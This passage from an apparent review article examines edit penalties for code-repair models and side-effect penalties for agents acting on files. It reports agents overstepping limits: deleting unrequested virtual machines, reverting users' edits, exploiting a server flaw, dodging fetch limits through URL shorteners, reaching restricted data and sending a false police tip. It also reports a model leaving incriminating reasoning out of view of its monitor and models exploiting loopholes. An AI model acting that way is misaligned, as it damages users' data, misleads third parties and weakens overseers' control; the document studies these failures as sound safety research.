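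So supervised training doesn't have to fail on unfamiliar bugs, though it did for Zhu and colleagues, and a success rate of 10% is still low. Neither paper compares PAFT with an edit penalty. Zhu and colleagues tested AdaPatcher-style preference training on their own data, without the bug locator. This training reached a Pass@1 of 71.8% with an excess of 0.064, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 for penalised reinforcement learning. When both methods used LoRA at rank 64, the gap in Pass@1 shrank to 1.4 percentage points, but preference training still had the larger excess, at 0.082 compared with 0.051.

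### From planted bugs to real ones

Zhu and colleagues also used Defects4J to test whether their models would make small edits when fixing real Java bugs, as they had with planted Python bugs. They included only bugs within a single method.

| Model | Pass rate | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
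| Qwen3 14B, before training | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3 14B, after training | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The smaller model edited 32% fewer tokens and the larger one 14% fewer, while pass rates barely changed. This is encouraging, because people wrote these bugs by accident and the training had included no Java. But the models fixed so few of the bugs that the averages cover only a small and probably easy part of the collection. The habit of making smaller edits therefore carries over to real bugs that the models can already fix, but it may not carry over to harder ones.

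*QiMeng-PRepair* tested transfer between Python and Verilog, which differ much more than Python and Java. Models trained with the penalty in one language made more precise repairs in the other, and their success rates stayed stable. When a model trained on Python for correctness alone repaired Verilog, its Pass@1 fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its fix₁@1 fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Training a model only to pass Python tests may therefore make it over-edit in languages the training didn't include.

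Transfer to whole repositories looks much less promising. Luo and colleagues had AdaPatcher and the *QiMeng-PRepair* method write new patches from the same descriptions and code that four existing repair systems had used on SWE-bench Verified.

| System whose tasks they repeated | Tasks solved by the system | By AdaPatcher | By the *QiMeng-PRepair* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 204 | 205 |
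| SWE-agent | 333 | 271 | 255 |
| Moatless | 354 | 265 | 252 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 276 | 264 |

Much of this loss may come from the models rather than from edit size, since the two methods train small models and the four systems used large commercial ones. Patch sizes are better evidence of whether the habit of making small edits carried over. Successful patches from the *QiMeng-PRepair* method still changed 19% to 462% more lines than the developers' patches, so learning to make small edits to a function evidently didn't teach the model to write compact patches for a repository.

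There is little evidence about models with more than 14 billion parameters. A penalty might work better on frontier models because they can solve many more repository tasks. However, they also edit more heavily in some cases, so they might need a different balance between correctness and edit size.

### Trimming a finished patch

Removing needless code afterwards requires no training and works with any model. Goel and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on patches that had already solved their SWE-bench Verified tasks. The methods couldn't rely on the benchmark's own tests, because those would not be available in ordinary use.

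The first method stops the agent as soon as its own tests all pass. The second is a self-audit, in which the model must justify each block of its patch and remove any it can't justify. The third runs the revert-and-retest check with only the tests the agent can see, and removes every block that those tests pass without. In the next table, recall is the share of unneeded code that the method removed, and precision is the share of removed code that was unneeded.

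| Method | Recall | Precision | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's tests first pass | – | – | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Revert and retest, agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Revert and retest, also using the repository's existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code was already in the patch by then. Revert-and-retest found about two thirds of the unneeded code, but it also removed needed code. With both sets of tests, it removed 863 blocks from 2,495 patches. Only about 400 of those blocks were unneeded, and about 270 patches no longer solved their tasks. Most of the mistakes were removals of code for behaviour that no visible test checked. The method could be applied to only 37% of the patches, since the rest had no suitable test command or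 failed an initial check.

The self-audit is safer, but it leaves most of the unneeded code in place. According to the researchers' extra checks on behaviour, about a third of the code it removed was needed, so some of the 98.2% of patches that still passed had probably lost something the developer would have wanted.

Asking a model to write a shorter patch is riskier than asking it to delete blocks. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the patches from the four repair systems and asked for more concise versions, the number of solved tasks fell by 8% to 15%. Rewriting a patch can introduce new mistakes, which may explain why it did worse than the self-audit.

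They did better by training Qwen3.5-27B to shorten long patches, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The model reduced the average patch from 242% more changed lines than the developer's to 4% more. The average number of solved tasks rose slightly, from 325 to 332. For each system, the model broke 19 to 28 correct patches but repaired 23 to 43 failing ones. This is the strongest result so far among the methods for trimming patches, although it requires a separate model and more than 5,000 training examples.

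### When the right change is large

A model that has learned to make small edits might patch a symptom instead of its cause, or avoid a refactoring that the code needs. No published study seems to have tested this in models trained with an edit penalty. Zhu and colleagues' planted bugs can't test it, because every known fix is tiny. The closest result with a penalty is from Zhong and colleagues, whose trained model sometimes failed to rename a type throughout a function when the task required it.

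Trimming patches too much can break them, as happened with Luo and colleagues' patch-shortening model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it left an average of 276 tasks solved, compared with 293 for the same model without any training. It trimmed too much even though 328 of its training examples were concise patches that it was supposed to leave unchanged. The DPO stage corrected this. Luo and colleagues credit DPO with teaching the model restraint, but they describe the rejected examples as patches larger than the developers' own, and it isn't obvious why training against those would make the model trim less.

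This is also a reason to be cautious about Goel and colleagues' suggestion to remove unneeded code from training examples before supervised fine-tuning. They haven't tested the suggestion, and using tests alone to identify unneeded code would mark much useful code for removal.

Two other findings may be signs of too little editing. Zhu and colleagues' SFT-trained model changed fewer tokens than the known fix in 21% of its correct repairs of a new type of bug. Some of these repairs may be neater than the known fix, while others may be narrow patches that happen to pass the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports an inspection of failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 31% of which fixed some of the bugs without any needless changes and missed the rest. The models had been instructed to edit minimally, but no comparable inspection was made without that instruction, so it may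 not be the cause. Removing the instruction lowered the measured share of bugs fixed, although the measure can miss a fix that is part of a larger rewrite.

A direct test would be fairly simple to build from existing material. Researchers could select repository tasks where the developer's patch had to change several functions, then use only those tasks to compare the same model trained with and without a penalty. They would also need tests that fail when a patch fixes only the symptom, since otherwise the narrower patch would look better.

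## Penalising side effects of agents that act on files and accounts

When a model rewrites a function, everything it changes is in the text it returns. An agent that runs commands can also delete files, alter a database, send an email or spend money, and the length of a command is a poor measure of how much it changes. On a Unix system, `rm -r drafts` deletes a whole folder, however many files it contains. A penalty for such an agent has to measure changes in the agent's environment, which brings back many of the problems that text editing mostly avoids.

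### Recording what the agent changed

The designer first needs a record of the environment before and after the task. This is fairly easy during training if the agent works in a container, an isolated environment that the designer can inspect. A program can list every file and database row at the start and at the end, then compare the lists. But the program can't record the state of somebody else's website, and emails leave the container, so the designer also has to log outgoing messages and requests.

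A penalty that compares two snapshots uses the starting state as its baseline, which gives the agent a reason to revert anything the user saves while it is working. Computing the penalty from a log of the agent's own commands removes this incentive because the log separates the agent's changes from everyone else's. The log also has to cover any scripts or other agents that the agent starts, or the agent could use them to evade the penalty.

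The designer of the penalty has to separate the changes the task required from the needless ones. Tests or a known minimal fix can help with this for a bug fix, but a request to tidy a mailbox comes with neither. The penalty also needs to be larger for changes that nobody can undo. Version control makes almost any edit to a program reversible, but a deleted file with no backup is gone, and nobody can reliably take back an email once someone has read it.

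### Forty files where three would do

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a full laptop. The disk holds three old installers of 8 GB each, which the user could download again. The agent deletes them, but it also deletes 37 small files totalling 6 GB. A backup has copies of 35 of these, but the other two are photographs with no other copy. The agent could instead have met the target by deleting one 25 GB home video, which also has no other copy.

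| What the agent deletes | Files deleted | Files lost for good | Deletions beyond what the request needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three installers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three installers and 37 other files | 40 | 2 | 37 |
| One home video | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A count of changes favours deleting the video, because that is the smallest change that frees enough space. A count of irreversible changes favours deleting the installers, but it leaves out the 35 files that the user now has to restore from the backup. The check against the request flags the 37 needless deletions, but it doesn't distinguish between deleting the video and deleting the installers, because either achieves what the user asked for.

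Even the last column is harder to compute than it looks. The revert-and-retest method that Goel and colleagues used on code would restore one file at a time and check whether 20 GB is still free. Because the agent has freed 30 GB, restoring any single file leaves at least 22 GB free, so all 40 deletions would look unnecessary, including the installers. The designer instead has to search for the smallest set of deletions that would have been enough.

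A combined penalty could be

penalty = needless changes + 10 × irreversible changes

This gives 0 for the installers, 10 for the video and 57 for the 40 files, which is a sensible order. But if the task is worth 1 point and λ is 0.05, deleting the video earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and doing nothing earns 0, so an agent that hasn't found the installers will delete the video. Raising the weight from 10 to 25 prevents this, because deleting the video then earns −0.25. However, sending an email the user asked for is also one irreversible change, so it also earns −0.25 and the agent won't send it.

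The extra weight should therefore apply only to irreversible changes that the user didn't ask for or wouldn't accept. A person or another model has to judge what the request covers, because a snapshot or a count can't show this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), specified by name. The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. Checking the affected machines against the request would have caught the error, but counting them would not, because the user had authorised the deletion of three.

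### Training agents to leave users' work alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI has trained its coding agents against this side effect. The behaviour resembles interference, although the card doesn't attribute it to a penalty.

To reduce this behaviour, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same method for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it again, along with extra instructions in the command-line tool for the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

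This addresses one kind of damage that the designers had already noticed, much like a negative reward for breaking a vase, so it isn't an impact penalty in the sense of the earlier work. Its advantage is that training needs no general measure of change, because the simulated user made the edits and the designers know exactly what the agent should preserve.

OpenAI also built a test of whether agents preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. A higher score is better, and 1 is perfect.

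| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

The scores rose after the training began, but they don't show how much of the improvement the training caused, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the same model with and without it, and these models differ in many other ways. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with the model for which OpenAI also added the extra instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without relying on especially cautious prompts. That change may explain why Sol's score is slightly lower than GPT-5.5's.

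### Avoiding damage and finishing the job

An agent that does nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, just as the idle agents in SafeLife had few side effects. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a combined score, which requires the model to complete a challenging task correctly without overwriting data it should have left alone.

| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness |
|---|---|---|
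| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of test runs, Sol produced a correct result in only about half of the runs in which it left the data alone. GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sol on the first measure, but the two are equally good at doing the job safely. The combined score is more useful to users, but it doesn't show whether a failure came from incompetence or damage, so developers need to publish both scores.

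Cleaning up after a long task is harder still. The agent should remove its own temporary files and undo its own abandoned changes, but leave alone everything the user did in the meantime. The first of these is a kind of offsetting that people want, and failing at the second amounts to interference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training for this, in which agents had to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work. OpenAI then tested three models on difficult long runs:

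| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored best of the three on the simpler avoidance test but worst here. Learning not to revert a user's edits during a task evidently doesn't teach a model to distinguish its own work from the user's at the end. GPT-5.4 did much better after training on the harder problem, but if its scores are read the same way, it still failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half of the test.

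Some irreversible actions, such as payments, are easy for a designer to list. OpenAI trains models to ask the user for confirmation before these actions, following its own policy for high-risk actions and any rules a developer adds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Confirmation supplies the judgement missing from the disk-space example, since the user can refuse to delete the video. But an agent that constantly asks questions is like the robot that stands still. OpenAI has a separate test for whether agents ask needlessly to avoid work.

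### Side effects that training hasn't prevented

OpenAI also looks for unwanted behaviour that no specific test covers. It takes the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff, has a new model continue them in a simulated environment, and uses a monitor to grade the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The simulation is fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%.

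GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to a loose reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributes, and saw stronger effects when instructions emphasised persistence.

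Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, gives the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulation as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Even these low rates can cause many incidents, because a coding agent with many users takes a very large number of actions. Writing after Sol had deleted users' files, Vaughan argues that people should rely on sandboxes, approval rules and automatic checks for dangerous commands. A sandbox works as a constraint because it limits which files the agent can change. It protects everything outside the project folder, but inside the folder it allows needless deletions as well as necessary ones.

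Sol had been trained not to overwrite users' work, but it still ran the clean-up on the wrong virtual machines. One case can't show how well the training generalises, but it illustrates the limits of training against one kind of damage at a time. A list of forbidden actions works particularly badly for a model that treats everything not forbidden as allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office settings. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

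Part of the fall in flags could be due to the monitoring rather than the model's behaviour. For GPT-5.6, the monitor judged the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol. If the monitor still worked the same way, it may have missed more misbehaviour. The test of authorised targets is probably less affected if it looks at what the model did, but OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

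*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises tests of Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's coding tool. When testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. This kind of test is designed to provoke failures, so these rates can't be compared with OpenAI's. In Anthropic's ordinary monitoring, fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions circumvented a restriction.

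Side effects have also reached other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used URL-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages

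Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching the description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

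The report is good evidence that side effects happen outside artificial tests, though it gives examples rather than a rate. Some of its examples are also problems that a penalty on change would miss. The false tip is a single form submission, so it would add little to a count of changes, even though officers could waste time on it. Reading restricted data and shortening a web address change almost nothing, so the penalty for them would be close to zero even if every change were recorded. The problem in those cases is that the agent lacked permission, which a designer has to address through access rules or a check against what the user authorised.

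### Multiplying the deductions by twenty

If a penalised agent still causes harm, a designer might raise the penalty. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, although they penalised particular bad outcomes rather than change in general.

Researchers simulated 32 real sets of rules, such as tax or procurement regulations, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model wrote plans for someone acting under the rules, and a simulator scored the results. In a social-media environment, for example, a plan might earn 1 point for every 1,000 views and lose 100 if the platform suspended the account. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but with the normal deductions, reinforcement learning led it to plans that matched 61% of the loopholes the authorities later closed.

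The researchers then multiplied all the deductions by a coefficient λ of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left the gains unchanged. At λ = 20, the deduction for a suspended account would be 2,000 points. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but the model eventually found a fairly constant share of the loopholes, and it still found most of them at λ = 20.

This is probably because a plan that exploits a good loophole avoids the listed outcomes. If a plan earns 300 points and triggers no deduction, its score is 300 − λ × 0, which is 300 for every λ. Increasing λ removes plans that cause listed outcomes but leaves those the list doesn't cover.

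The training method may also reduce the effect of large deductions, much as the coefficient cancels out in code-repair training. Liu and colleagues ranked the plans in each group and based the reward partly on rank, so a plan that already ranks last loses nothing more when its deduction grows.

Closing loopholes one at a time didn't work either. After each round of training, the researchers added a rule against every loophole the model had used. In longer runs of 100 rounds in five of the environments, the model kept finding more. The researchers also tried a KL penalty in three of the 32 environments. On average, the model found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 70% without it.

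These were simulations, and another language model classified which plans matched which loopholes, though its classifications agreed with human judgement in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Impact penalties are meant to count changes that nobody listed, so the result doesn't directly refute them. But an impact penalty for an agent on a computer also depends on a list of the files, tables and messages that the designer chose to record. Raising λ can't discourage damage to anything outside that list, and it increases the penalty for useful changes to the items on it.

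### Relative reachability and AUP on a computer

Relative reachability and AUP were meant to avoid such lists by measuring what the agent could still do. In simple cases they would work on files too. Suppose each file on the laptop is either present or deleted, and the agent can restore any file that has a copy. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0 for deleting the three installers, 0.75 for deleting the 40 files and 0.5 for deleting the video, because each file lost for good halves the number of states the agent can reach. This ranks the three deletions in the same order as a count of irreversible changes would.

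Nobody could calculate an impact penalty state by state on a real computer, since just 40 files that are each present or deleted have about a trillion possible states. Files also have contents, and a small change to a configuration file can matter more than a deleted folder.

AUP avoids listing the states, but it needs Q-values for its auxiliary goals. Training with GRPO doesn't produce any Q-values, even for the main task. A designer could estimate them by running an agent on each auxiliary goal with and without the latest command. For a task with 50 commands, 30 goals and 8 attempts at each, this would take 50 × 30 × 2 × 8 = 24,000 extra runs.

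Both measures also need a baseline, and it isn't obvious what counts as doing nothing for such an agent. If it stops halfway through moving a database to a new format, the database may be unusable. Inaction from the start is a better baseline here, and if the agent works in a container, the designer can leave a second copy of the container idle for comparison. A live account has no second copy, and other people keep sending messages and changing files.

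A more practical version would use a few auxiliary goals that a program can check after the task. The designer could test whether the user can still log in, open each document and restore last week's backup, then penalise the agent for anything that no longer works. As with AUP's task-related goals, the designer would have to think of the goals but not of every way the agent could block them. OpenAI's reward for preserving a user's edits resembles a single goal of this kind, although OpenAI doesn't describe it in terms of AUP.

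Text games offer a simpler setting, because the agent chooses from a short list of actions and researchers can label the consequences in advance. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 such games with labels for harm, deception and power-seeking. Agents trained only for reward tended to behave less ethically. The researchers gave language models moral instructions, and they made agents trained by reinforcement learning less likely to choose actions that a separate model classified as harmful. Both methods reduced harmful behaviour, but the agents generally earned somewhat less reward.

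*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later brought AUP closer to this kind of agent with an experiment in text-adventure games. But such games come with labels for which actions are violations, whereas an agent on someone's laptop may have no way to know that a video is the only copy.
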